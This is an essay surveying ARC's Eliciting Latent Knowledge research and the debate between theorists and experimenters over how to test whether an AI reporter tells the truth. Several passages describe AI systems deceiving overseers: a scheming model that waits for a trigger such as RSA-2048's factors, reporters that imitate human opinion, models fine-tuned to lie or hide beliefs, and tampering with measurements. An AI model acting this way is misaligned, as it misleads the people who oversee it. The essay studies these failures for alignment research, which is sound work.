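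Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth and sufficiently high precision, their best algorithm needs a factor of n less computing time than sampling as the width n grows. At lower precision, they proved only that it can match sampling. The proofs assume that each unit applies a polynomial, but the tests used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. This pattern fits the researchers' conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width. Their code does less arithmetic than sampling but often takes longer to run, because they have not optimised it for the hardware.

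ARC also estimated how often a unit's value after four layers exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples need, the method kept its error under 30 per cent for events as rare as about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to roughly one in 57 million, which is still much more likely than one in a billion. To test training on estimates, they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

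ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares estimating the behavior of random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, and ARC expects it to be much harder. Low-order statistics matter most in a random network, but training can make particular high-order ones matter too, and the estimator would need advice about which to track. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but had no full solution.

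ARC has another reason to track training instead of analysing the finished network. An obfuscated program can hide everything except its inputs and outputs. The breaker used this to defeat proposals to look for a model of a person inside the reporter. ARC concedes that analysing an obfuscated network would be hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it, before anything can obfuscate it.

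### What a computation can refute

In ARC's original game, people could reject a proposal without running an experiment, but in this later work experiments can show that a theoretical prediction is wrong. Wu and colleagues ran each test network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true average, then checked their predictions against it. For example, their analysis implied that the error would stop shrinking as networks got wider if they left out two refinements of the algorithm, and this happened when they tested it.

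The matching sampling principle is harder to refute than a particular algorithm. A single failure refutes the claim that a training method works in every plausible situation. Under the principle, a good estimator exists for each architecture, so a bad estimator does not refute it, while one good enough estimator confirms it for that architecture. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on deeper random networks, where its own methods break down. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entrant's write-up, reports that a blend of 75 per cent propagation and 25 per cent sampling did better than either alone on networks 16 layers deep. ARC can reply that a purely mechanistic algorithm would do better still and nobody has found it yet, and no contest result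 could rule that out. Repeated failure would still be some evidence against the principle, and ARC says that continued failure on toy examples of structured networks would be "a huge red flag".

Even a successful estimator would not settle whether a reporter is honest, because it predicts only how often the catastrophe detector will raise an alarm. If the detector relies on the vault's camera, a photograph over the lens prevents an alarm, and a perfect estimate would be zero alarms even though the diamond was gone. ARC assigns this problem to mechanistic anomaly detection, which the overview lists as an optional part of the plan and describes as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview also treats distinguishing between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem, within what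 it calls the most neglected part of the agenda. This distinction is close to the one between the direct translator and the human simulator.

### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi was a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. ARC supported him in writing down his reasons and recommends the resulting posts to readers who want to understand the objections. The posts predate most of the work on matching sampling. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) puts the ambitious version's chance of success at about zero.

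ARC assumed a catastrophe detector that was reliable but too slow to check every action, perhaps a weaker, trusted model with a great deal of time to think. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can be sure such a model would stay trustworthy while thinking for that long. Even with a perfect detector, ARC would have to find which parts of the main model affect the detector's verdicts, to avoid wasting effort explaining the rest, and he knew of no plan for doing so.

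He is also sceptical about estimating how often dangerous inputs occur. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide about 8 times in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If a tenth of the prompts with one property had all three, the rate would be one in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher, and the test would probably still contain no such prompt. This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so studying the network can't reveal it.

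ARC answered at the time that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model knows. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what that meant. If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to striking, then extracting that probability is the original ELK problem again.

A scheming model might also wait for a signal that developers can't put into any test. In an example of Christiano's, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. Any distribution of inputs that developers can construct gives the right factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated probability of disaster would be just as small and would have almost no effect on training. Neyman and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say that the method must allow for distributions from which nobody can draw samples, but they don't show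 how to build such a method.

Matolcsi counts ARC's results on small language models as negative for its approach, because a standard method beat the one the approach inspired. He is more hopeful about a modest use of the same idea, in which developers train to lower the estimate without interpreting it as a real probability. He thinks experiments along these lines, with tools far simpler than ARC's, could be fairly useful. He also thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's own work will produce some practical technique, even if the full plan fails.

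### ARC's reply

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments, accepting that the plan was vague when Matolcsi wrote and saying that the new answers are bolder and easier to falsify. In 2025 ARC still thought some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, might be brute facts, with no explanation. This concession was dangerous because "the model tells the truth" might then be one too. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. On this view, it should be possible to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games.

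With this reply, ARC also no longer has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve explaining. It now wants one explanation, about as long as the network's weights, that helps answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question itself.

For real data, ARC would learn simple facts about the world by observation, then take them as given when explaining the network's behaviour mechanistically. In its overview, ARC defends treating the world and the network differently because training may have optimised the network to fool people, while nobody has optimised nature to do so. This justifies estimating from samples how often people write rude prompts, but it doesn't help with combinations too rare to appear in the samples. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could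 avoid the problem of real data, and the 2026 reply postpones that problem until the chess-like cases work.

Nobody has yet tested the new answers on a fully trained network. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He also thinks that if the work fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

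## How much a successful probe should change one's mind

ARC can check its estimates for random networks, because anyone with enough computing time can run the network and find the true average. Reporters are harder to check, because someone has to know independently whether the statements a probe scores as true really are true, and in the cases that worry ARC nobody does. Experimenters therefore choose questions they can answer themselves, which limits what a probe's success can show about those cases.

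### What each experiment could have caught

The table compares the cases on four points that matter for ELK. The entry in the last column often depends on which person the simulator imitates.

| Case | Who knew the true answer? | Were labels or signals ever wrong? | Did model and humans share concepts? | Would a human simulator have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's game on paper | The breaker, who invents the situation | Usually not, by assumption | Often not, by assumption | Yes, in the breaker's test case |
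| Christiano's French experiment (a plan) | Bilingual people | No, but the trainers have no labels for tone | Yes | Yes if it imitates the trainers, no if it imitates a bilingual person |
| CCS on ordinary benchmarks | The makers of the benchmarks | CCS uses no labels | Yes | Rarely, since careful people agree with the benchmark |
| CCS with Alice's planted opinion | The makers of the benchmarks | Alice's opinion was wrong half the time | Yes | Yes if it imitates Alice |
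| Quirky models | The experimenters | Not in the probe's training, but Bob's answers were | Yes | Yes if it imitates Bob, no if it imitates a well-informed person |
| Measurement tampering | The designers, or GPT-4 for the stories | Never in the trusted set, sometimes in the untrusted one | Yes | Yes if it imitates an overseer who trusts the measurements |
| ARC's estimates for random networks | Anyone who runs the network often enough | There were no labels | The question doesn't arise | There was no reporter to test |
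| The vault | Nobody | Yes, without anyone noticing | Perhaps not | Yes, but nobody would see it fail |

In every experiment on a reporter, the model and the humans shared concepts, so none of these results bears on ontology mismatch. The last column varies more. A test detects a human simulator only if the simulated person gets the question wrong and the experimenter gets it right. Most of the experiments meet this condition for some poorly informed person, such as Bob or an auditor looking at a forged website. They don't meet it for a person who knows as much as the experimenter, because the experimenter's own answers are the ones counted as correct. The blog posts that Wen and colleagues used come closest to an exception, since the bloggers supplied the labels.

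Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They relate their design to "sandwiching". In sandwiching, a method may use labels only from non-experts or from people working under an artificial handicap, and experts who know more than the model then grade the result. They avoided questions that are hard even for the experts, because they could not have told whether a method had worked.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. A test can be ambiguous in the same way, and then adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help.

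The most informative tests therefore use mistakes that the experimenter knows about and the simulated person doesn't. One of the quirky datasets has a mistake of this kind, which came from real labelling work. Bob has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The people who wrote the sentences tended to put words like "not" and "never" into the contradictions, and Bob decides by those words alone.

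### An observation, a forecast and a guarantee

A result might bear on three different claims: that a failure someone has described occurs in a trained network, that a method will work on future systems, or that nobody can tell a plausible story in which the method fails. ARC wants a guarantee of the third, which is stronger than the other two.

An experiment can show directly that a failure occurs, and one clear instance is enough. Instances are not always clear, as Farquhar and colleagues conceded about the probes that seemed to follow Alice's explicit opinion. Not finding the failure is weaker evidence, because it only limits how common the failure could be in networks like those tested, and ARC's breaker never claimed that it was common.

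A forecast depends on how far future systems and methods resemble present ones. Farquhar and colleagues forecast similar trouble for later unsupervised methods, partly because CCS and PCA gave similar answers despite resting on different ideas. Later results were mixed. ICM did far better than CCS on ordinary benchmarks, but a related method that needs less compute still marked liberal opinions as correct. Expecting probes to keep working on larger models is the same kind of inference from the same kind of evidence, so it would be inconsistent to accept one forecast and dismiss the other merely for extrapolating.

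Passing a test does not by itself make a worst-case guarantee more likely. In *My research methodology*, Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and one surviving story is enough to make the guarantee false. For someone who accepts ARC's standard, the human simulator story had already reduced the probability of a guarantee for CCS to zero, and good scores on ten datasets did not raise it, since only a result that contradicts the story could do so.

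### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that training a reporter on some future system will produce either a direct translator or a human simulator, and that the two are equally likely. Someone tests a reporter on a current model, and it passes. Write T for the translator and S for the simulator. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | pass) = P(pass | T) / [P(pass | T) + P(pass | S)].

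If both reporters would pass with probability 0.9, the result is 0.9/1.8, or 50 per cent, so passing the test leaves the probability unchanged. This is the case for the easy questions in ARC's vault.

Suppose that a translator passes with probability 0.9 and a simulator with probability 0.2. The translator might fail because the probe reads the wrong layer, and the simulator might pass because it imitates an unusually well-informed person. If the current model and the future system are certain to end up with the same kind of reporter, a pass raises the probability that the future reporter is a translator from 50 per cent to 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent.

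That certainty is unrealistic. Suppose there is only a 30 per cent chance that the test bears on future systems. Otherwise the current model's reporter is a translator or a simulator with equal probability, whatever the future one turns out to be, so it passes with probability 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. The two chances of a pass become

P(pass | T) = 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.55 = 0.655

P(pass | S) = 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.55 = 0.445.

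The probability of a translator is then 0.655/1.1, or about 60 per cent. The table also shows what happens after a failure and what a perfect test would achieve.

| Test | Chance of a pass given T | Chance of a pass given S | Probability of T after a pass | Probability of T after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reporters usually pass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Separates them, and certainly bears on future systems | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
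| Separates them, with a 30% chance of bearing on future systems | 0.655 | 0.445 | 60% | 38% |
| Never wrong about the current model, with the same 30% chance | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65% | 35% |

All the inputs are invented, but the pattern in the last row doesn't depend on their exact values. Even a test that identifies the current reporter with certainty leaves the forecast at 65 per cent, so further tests on the same model can't raise it further. A perfect test would raise the forecast to 95 per cent only if there were a 90 per cent chance that it bears on future systems.

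By contrast, evidence about the current model accumulates quickly. One pass multiplies the odds in favour of a translator by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the tests make independent errors, two passes multiply the odds by about 20, which is enough for 95 per cent. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or the human labels, as long as it is wrong in different cases. Two probes that read the same activations would probably make many of the same errors.

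Cooney distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors that correspond roughly to these levels of confidence. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors alongside other tools, even if it only picks up something correlated with lying. Moderate evidence is enough for that. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims about what a model believes with 95 per cent confidence, as part of an argument that a system is safe. One such claim is that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney considers the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach for current methods.

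The chance that a test bears on future systems is the hardest input to estimate. Christiano's main worry in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* was that a language model might find the French test too easy, which would lower this chance.

### What counts as a trial

A long run of successes is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. If a reporter fails on a share p of questions, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random questions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. So 3,000 clean trials justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This bound holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, and a planner that searches for plans the reporter will approve doesn't draw them that way.

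The number of trials also depends on what one wants to generalise to. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of twelve datasets and eight language models. Six of the eight are Pythia models, and the other two are a Llama and a Mistral model. A probe that had worked perfectly on all 96 would therefore have been tested on only eight language models from three families.

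| What the conclusion is about | Independent trials | Failure rate that the data rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind, if there were 3,000 | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| New quirky models made in the same way | 96 | Above 3% |
| New language models | 8 | Above 31% |
| New families of language model | 3 | Above 63% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each row is a random sample of future cases, and nobody has a random sample of future AI systems. ARC's question about how training shapes a much stronger predictor is closest to the last row, where perfect results would still be consistent with failure in most new families.

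The results varied around the averages, both by subject and by how researchers trained the probe. On the hard questions with Bob's name, the best method recovered 40 per cent of the gap for science and 92 per cent for the hemispheres of cities. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap on average when trained on Alice's easy questions, but 15 per cent when trained on all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended.

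### Did the model know the answer?

The calculation assumes that the test model has the knowledge the reporter should report. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that experimenters often can't be sure of this. They are interested in strategic deception, in which an AI sets out to give someone a false belief, and they borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly when it sees a certain name is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player.

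Intention matters less for ELK, since a human simulator can mislead people without intending to. Knowledge still matters, and there is good evidence that the quirky models keep it. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the last layer with the true labels, and these scored almost the same for Bob (an AUROC of 0.862) as for Alice (0.867), so the information was still there when the model gave Bob's answers. It is less clear whether the model in any sense believed it, because training may have taught the model that Bob's name changes which answer counts as right. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility for any model that answers wrongly on a trigger.

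Other test models look weaker. Cooney examined seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to treat its user as a woman while denying that it knew, assumed the user was a man in 23 per cent of new situations. Cooney's own versions did better. Asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective reveals the speaker's gender, one reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form. But the better of Cooney's two base models produced the intended behaviour in only 78 per cent of such cases.

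If we don't know what a model believes, a lie detector's score can be too high or too low. Suppose a model believes half of the statements labelled as its lies. A perfect detector would flag only the other half and raise no false alarms, so it would look mediocre, with a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent (the average of 50 and 100). A detector that only reacted to the style of the fine-tuned answers could score 100 per cent without detecting any lies. Cooney concludes that earlier results, good and bad, are hard to interpret.

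Verifying beliefs first doesn't fully solve the problem, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a kind of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that someone has some way of detecting. Cooney's models revealed their beliefs in their written reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on written reasoning will label as "honest" every deception that a model carries out without writing it down, so their test can't distinguish a general detector from one that responds only to deception in words.

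Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether detectors will generalise from simple cases to strategic ones, though they do not predict that detectors will fail to. In the calculation, the chance that a test bears on future systems could be 30 per cent or 90, and there are no examples from which to estimate it. Smith and colleagues think this matters even if the true figure is high, because a company that might pause a deployment over a detector's alarm needs evidence that the detector works.

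### What experiments can still contribute to the worst case

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that experiments inform ARC's question, because experimenters can build the situation a breaker describes. If a trained network behaves as the story describes, a builder can no longer dismiss the story as implausible. Roger and colleagues came close to this when a probe learned to predict whether the overseer would find signs of tampering, not whether there had been any. A theorist can reply that such results come too late, because under ARC's rules the story had already defeated the method.

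The reply is correct about the verdict. But ARC's game doesn't formally define "plausible", and an actual example settles disputes that judgement leaves open. The examples so far are partly artificial, though. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their datasets by hand, using 29 templates for easy actions and 76 for hard ones in the diamond set, rather than training an AI to tamper. Their result shows that a probe can make this mistake, but not that an AI would tamper in these ways.

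Experiments can also test what a story assumes. For instance, the breaker's reply to consistency checks assumes that the effort a bad reporter needs to look consistent doesn't grow with the predictor's size, and researchers could try to measure that effort for networks of many sizes. But the breaker can switch to a different predictor whenever a measurement contradicts his story. Each switch weakens the story, because he has to assume more than before, but ARC's rules don't limit how often he can do it.

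A trend across many model sizes is harder for a breaker to dismiss than a measurement on one network, because it gives some reason to expect the next system to follow. The improvement with capability that Cooney found, for example, held across 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, but only when a prompt had told the models to lie. If lying learned in training doesn't follow the same trend, extrapolating from prompted lying would give the wrong forecast.

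Christiano and colleagues have a more basic reason for trusting simple cases. They would find it strange if a reporter worked on a realistic predictor but failed on a simple Bayes net, since nothing about the Bayes net seems to force a reporter to lie. Christiano adds elsewhere that he hasn't seen any alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. If he is right, a method's failure on paper is a good reason to expect it to fail in practice, and seeing it work in practice should do little to restore confidence in it. But this too is partly an empirical claim. Training on human text might make truth easy to read from a network, and a simple imagined predictor would not have had that training.

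Experiments seem well suited to measuring the overhead a reporter adds. ARC's problem statement requires the model with a reporter to do its original job about as well and as fast as before, and to need about as much computation in training. Christiano wrote that he would be thrilled if a solution came to depend on quantities that researchers could measure and plot against model size. But in several of the breaker's cases, translation takes more computation as the predictor grows, so a low overhead on a small network may not last. And if nobody can tell which kind of reporter training has produced, an experimenter who finds an accurate one with low overhead may have measured the overhead of a simulator. Test beds with known answers, like the quirky models, help only with the simulators they can expose.

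Theorists object least to the hope that experiments will reveal failures nobody imagined. Christiano himself wanted such surprises sooner rather than later. But experiments can reveal only the failures of systems that exist. The failures ARC most fears require knowledge no human has, and small models can't show us those.

Theory can make the search for surprises more efficient. Christiano and colleagues expected that knowing where a strategy fails in theory would help experimenters decide what to measure. This happened with CCS, where the theorem about its loss prompted Farquhar and colleagues to try adding random words.

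## Why theorists and experimenters judged progress differently

When CCS beat zero-shot answers by four points in 2022, experimenters had some reason to call it progress. Under ARC's rules it didn't count as progress, because a breaker could still describe a network in which the method would find human opinion instead of truth. The two groups mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much anyone can learn before the dangerous systems exist, and about what counts as learning.

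### ARC's case for starting on paper

Christiano and colleagues feared that a safety method could fail with little warning soon after AI passed human level. They gave the example of methods that rely on AI being unable to outsmart people.

They also thought theory was the more efficient way to search. Ideas are quicker to try on paper, and they have to meet a stricter standard there, which eliminates most of them early. The models of 2021 were also too weak for experiments on the hardest cases. ARC feared that there might be little time between when such experiments became easy and when people urgently needed the answer.

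The 2021 report describes two kinds of optimist. Some expected ELK to be easy, perhaps because training on easy questions would simply generalise. Others expected it to be hard for superintelligent AI, but thought that weaker AI, trained on tasks people can break into checkable pieces, would help solve it first. Nobody had argued to Christiano and colleagues that ELK would be a real problem in practice but that leaving it unsolved would be fine. To show how odd that view would be, they imagined people trusting AIs that were building a complicated factory in Tanzania, with no way to find out whether it made tiny drones meant to kill them. Both kinds of optimist rely on forecasts that a worst-case solution would make unnecessary.

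Christiano put the chance that such a solution to ELK exists at about 50 per cent. He based similar optimism in *My research methodology* partly on theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He would therefore also consider it a success to find a simple case that defeats every method anyone can think of. An experimenter who wants a better reporter would find it harder to see that as progress.

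Christiano also had an intuition that the failure ought to be avoidable. A critic in the comments objected that nobody could yet even sketch a training method that avoids it. Christiano agreed that the failure was in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but compared it to a software flaw. Opening a compressed file should never let a stranger record your keystrokes, he argued, and programmers who do their job properly can ensure this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. The comparison explains why he hoped for a guarantee, but it doesn't answer the objection, because programmers already know how to write a safe program for opening files.

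### Feedback without a laboratory

Many machine-learning researchers told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback loops and is too loosely connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues shared much of this concern. They thought robust progress was very difficult without something that serves the same purpose as experiments or proofs, and they suspected that many questions in alignment theory are subtly ill-posed.

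They answered that the builder-breaker game supplies enough feedback. The players use only proposals and counterexamples that they believe they could make precise, so they rarely end up arguing about whether a strategy "really solves the problem". If they try to make an idea precise and can't, they treat that as a failure they can learn from. They connect the game to real risks by saying that each of their counterexamples has an underlying story in which a strong AI deliberately and permanently takes control away from people.

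*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* accepts that good feedback from the real world is harder to get in theory, but uses an example to show how a precise goal can replace it. Suppose someone wants a method that sorts n numbers with fewer than 2n · log₂n comparisons. For the list 4, 2, 1, 3, the limit is 2 · 4 · log₂4 = 16, and anyone can count the comparisons by hand. If the goal is only that sorting should be "fast enough", it is much harder to show that a method fails. But hand-made tests can mislead much as benchmarks do. The essay warns that a clever algorithm may pass every test only because the tests are so easy that a plain preference for simple answers would pass them too.

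A commenter on *My research methodology* doubted that telling stories was really a short cut. One failure story is enough to reject a method, but accepting a method means ruling out every plausible story, and the commenter guessed that this requires understanding how the method behaves. Another commenter described the logic of the game in a way that helps to locate the difficulty. The claim that ARC wants to establish has the form

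there is a method m such that, for every plausible situation s, m works in s.

A search can alternate between the two halves. It starts with any m and looks for an s where that m fails. It adds that s to a list, looks for an m that works for everything on the list, and repeats. For example, to find the smallest number divisible by every whole number from 1 to 10, we can start with 1, which fails for 2. We then try 2, which fails for 3, and continue with 6, 12, 60, 420 and 840, which also fail. The eighth attempt, 2,520, is the answer.

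The first commenter worried about the final step, where we have to know that 2,520 has no failures left. This is easy with only ten cases to try. ARC has no list of all plausible situations, so its search stops when people can't think of another failure story. Christiano replied that the field was a long way from that point and could make quick progress until then. He said it was an open question how close the resulting method would be to working, though he suspected it would have the right basic shape. The players would then try to explain why no failure story can exist.

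The same commenter worried that solutions might work on toy cases but fail on practical ones. Christiano had already granted in the post that a method is more likely to work for simple forms of reasoning and fail for complex ones than the reverse. He took this as a reason to start with the simple cases and move on to the complex ones later. On that view, a method must pass the toy cases, but passing them doesn't answer the experimenters' question about real networks.

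### Different reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris's post on worst-case thinking lists several reasons to assume that things will go as badly as they can. The reasons support different conclusions, and Shlegeris wrote the list after noticing a mistake caused by confusing two of them.

| Reason to assume the worst | What has to be true | Does it apply to ELK? |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | An opponent searches for gaps in your checks | To the planner, yes, but not to gradient descent |
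| Most of the options are bad | Choosing among them without care usually goes wrong | Only if training usually yields human simulators, which nobody has established |
| You want one solution that covers every case | The hardest version of the problem is still solvable | Yes, and it is close to ARC's own reason |
| Your work matters most in worlds worse than you expect | You think a good outcome is more likely than not | It depends on the researcher's forecast |
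| Many unlikely things could each cause a failure | The risks are numerous and mostly separate | Partly, since one method may face several counterexamples |

The planner counts as an opponent even if it doesn't want to deceive anyone. This justifies a strict standard for the finished reporter but not for the training method. ELK in its basic form doesn't require a deceiver, and Christiano and colleagues list the incentives of powerful optimizers among the problems they leave aside. If the model were trying to hide what it knew, the planner argument would apply to the model too.

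ARC therefore makes its demand on the training method mainly because it wants a general solution. Shlegeris suggests that when someone calls a scenario far-fetched, a researcher with this motive can agree and still work on it, because a solution would cover the easier cases too. But this defence fails if someone shows that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible.

That condition is where theorists and experimenters part. One commenter on the post, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, expected most such assumptions to make the problem entirely impossible. The commenter was more hopeful that many assumptions grounded in experiments would stay true all the way to very advanced AI. If q(m, s) measures how well method m does in situation s, then

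min over s of q(m, s) ≤ average over s of q(m, s).

A method that is good enough in the worst case is therefore good enough on average, but there may be no such method. In machine learning there often isn't, since no method can predict an arbitrary sequence of coin tosses. Another commenter replied that it depends on how one states the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions, but a forecaster who follows several advisers can guarantee doing nearly as well as the best of them. ELK's goal is relative in a similar way, because the reporter has to report only what the predictor knows, not everything about the vault. This makes the goal more realistic than always being right, though it doesn't show that the goal can be reached.

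If the probability p of disaster follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that falls as alignment research advances, the effect of a small amount of extra research is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same project helps about 25 times as much in the first case. People who expect things to go well should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who expect disaster should work on worlds that are better than they expect. Two researchers who agree on every result in the ELK literature could still reasonably choose different projects because they disagree about how likely disaster is.

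The argument from many unlikely risks also depends on how many risks there are and how likely each one is. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the people labelling the training data and corrupts it. That sounds improbable, but there may be a hundred similar scenarios. If each had a 1 per cent chance and they were independent, at least one would occur with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The breaker's counterexamples in the 2021 report add up in this way only when several threaten the same proposal, and most of them defeat different ones.

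Mary Phuong, a colleague of Shlegeris's, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. ARC's worst-case standard is an answer to the second question. Much of the irritation with ARC's strange predictors comes from reading the standard as an answer to the first, as though ARC expected real networks to look like the breaker's.

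### Broken security proofs

Both sides appeal to cryptography. In *My research methodology*, Christiano notes that early cryptographers also worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that exact definitions of security emerged only gradually. He hopes that "plausible failure story" will become precise in the same way. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Dai also asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be very confident that the definitions, assumptions and proofs were right.

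Even a correct proof of security covers less than its name suggests. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, opens with an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that an attacker who could decrypt its messages could also factor a large number into primes. People believe that this is hard, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The proof also doesn't cover a thief who copies the message from the recipient's screen.

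SSH, the protocol that many people use to log in to distant computers, gives a more instructive case. Proofs of this kind describe a game. An attacker submits pairs of messages, and the system encrypts either the left or the right message of each pair, depending on a hidden bit b. The attacker then makes a guess b′, and the attacker's advantage is

|P(b′ = b) − ½|,

which is 0 for someone who guesses at random. A system is secure in this sense if every realistic attacker has a tiny advantage. Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, describe how an earlier team proposed variants of SSH's packet format and proved them secure in a slightly extended version of the game.

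Albrecht, Paterson and Watson then found attacks on SSH that the existing proofs did not cover, and tried them on OpenSSH, a real implementation. They could recover 32 bits of a secret text with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about 16,000 times better than guessing. They could also recover 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴. A random guess would be right as often, but these attackers could verify when they had succeeded. The flaws lay partly in the basic design of SSH. Paterson and Watson later wrote a new formal analysis that takes account of decryption whose behaviour depends on the secret text.

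Christiano was not sure how much such cases should worry him, and said that studying them one by one might make him more pessimistic. But in his experience, theorists can easily think of hypothetical attacks on a real system, and the trouble is that people who build systems rarely prioritize security. He expected that someone with theoretical training, himself included, could take almost any published proof and quickly find attacks it failed to exclude. He suggested SSH as a test, and guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in its security proof. He also doubted the analogy between cryptography and alignment, because cryptographers have to withstand attackers who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating the attacker.

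The SSH case seems to support Dai on one point and the experimenters on another. The attack relied on something the proofs' model of the attacker had left out, not on an error in the proofs. If experts can omit something important from a model of a protocol that people wrote, they can surely do so with a network that nobody designed in detail. The attackers ran their attack on real software, which showed that the omission mattered. Christiano's defence is that ARC's breaker is more paranoid than the people who approve security proofs for practical use. He proposed comparing the two on the same system, but nobody has done so.

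But he didn't want to rely on paper arguments alone. Before using a method where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, tests on inputs designed to cause failure, and training runs made as unfavourable as the safety argument allows. He would also test other claims that rest on similarly structured arguments, which people can do without having the dangerous system. If a style of argument repeatedly leads to wrong predictions about networks people can check, they have a reason to distrust it for networks they can't check.

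### The experimenters' standard

Burns stated the other standard in an interview about CCS, saying that the problems researchers study now should be "as analogous as possible" to those that future systems will pose. Burns found much theoretical work hard to verify and in some ways "too worst case", since real networks generalize remarkably well, perhaps because of some useful structure that no theory predicts.

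Burns also criticized experiments. Training on human feedback works with current models because people can judge their answers, and Burns expected it to break down once people can't. CCS avoids human labels partly to remove this difference between current and future models. An experiment with an excellent score can therefore still fail Burns's standard if its method depends on people judging the answers.

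Jenner and the others who planned benchmarks for mechanistic anomaly detection supply the other half of the standard, which is steady improvement on increasingly difficult tests. People who disagree about other things can agree that a detector's AUROC has risen from 0.82 to 0.94, though they may not agree that the benchmark resembles the future problem. Theorists similarly have to judge whether a story is plausible, as Christiano's exchange with Shah showed, so both halves of the standard depend on judgement when applied to systems that don't exist yet.

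In computer security, the custom known as "POC || GTFO" is to dismiss anyone who reports a flaw without a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* argues that this custom helps correct a bias. A vague prediction that companies will have security incidents looks wise after an incident, but nobody notices the companies that have none. People outside the industry often call its standards "horrific", although online banking works well nearly all the time. Stories about how AI could fail benefit from the same bias, because a year without a disaster refutes none of them.

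ARC can answer that it doesn't offer its stories as predictions, and that a working demonstration is easiest to demand where failures are visible. An attacker who recovers 32 bits of a secret knows it, and a car that fails a crash test is visibly damaged. But a reporter that has become a human simulator gives answers that seem sensible to everyone who can check them. Someone who wants a demonstration before believing in that failure may first have to build a test with known answers, and people would then argue again about whether the test is analogous.

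### Are the models still too weak?

In 2021 ARC could say that models were too weak for experiments on the hardest parts of ELK. By December 2026 this was no longer true in the same sense. The attacks and attempted cover-ups that Lindsey describes show that models can now do some of what the SmartVault story imagines. AI systems also prove major open theorems, so they sometimes discover things that no person knew.

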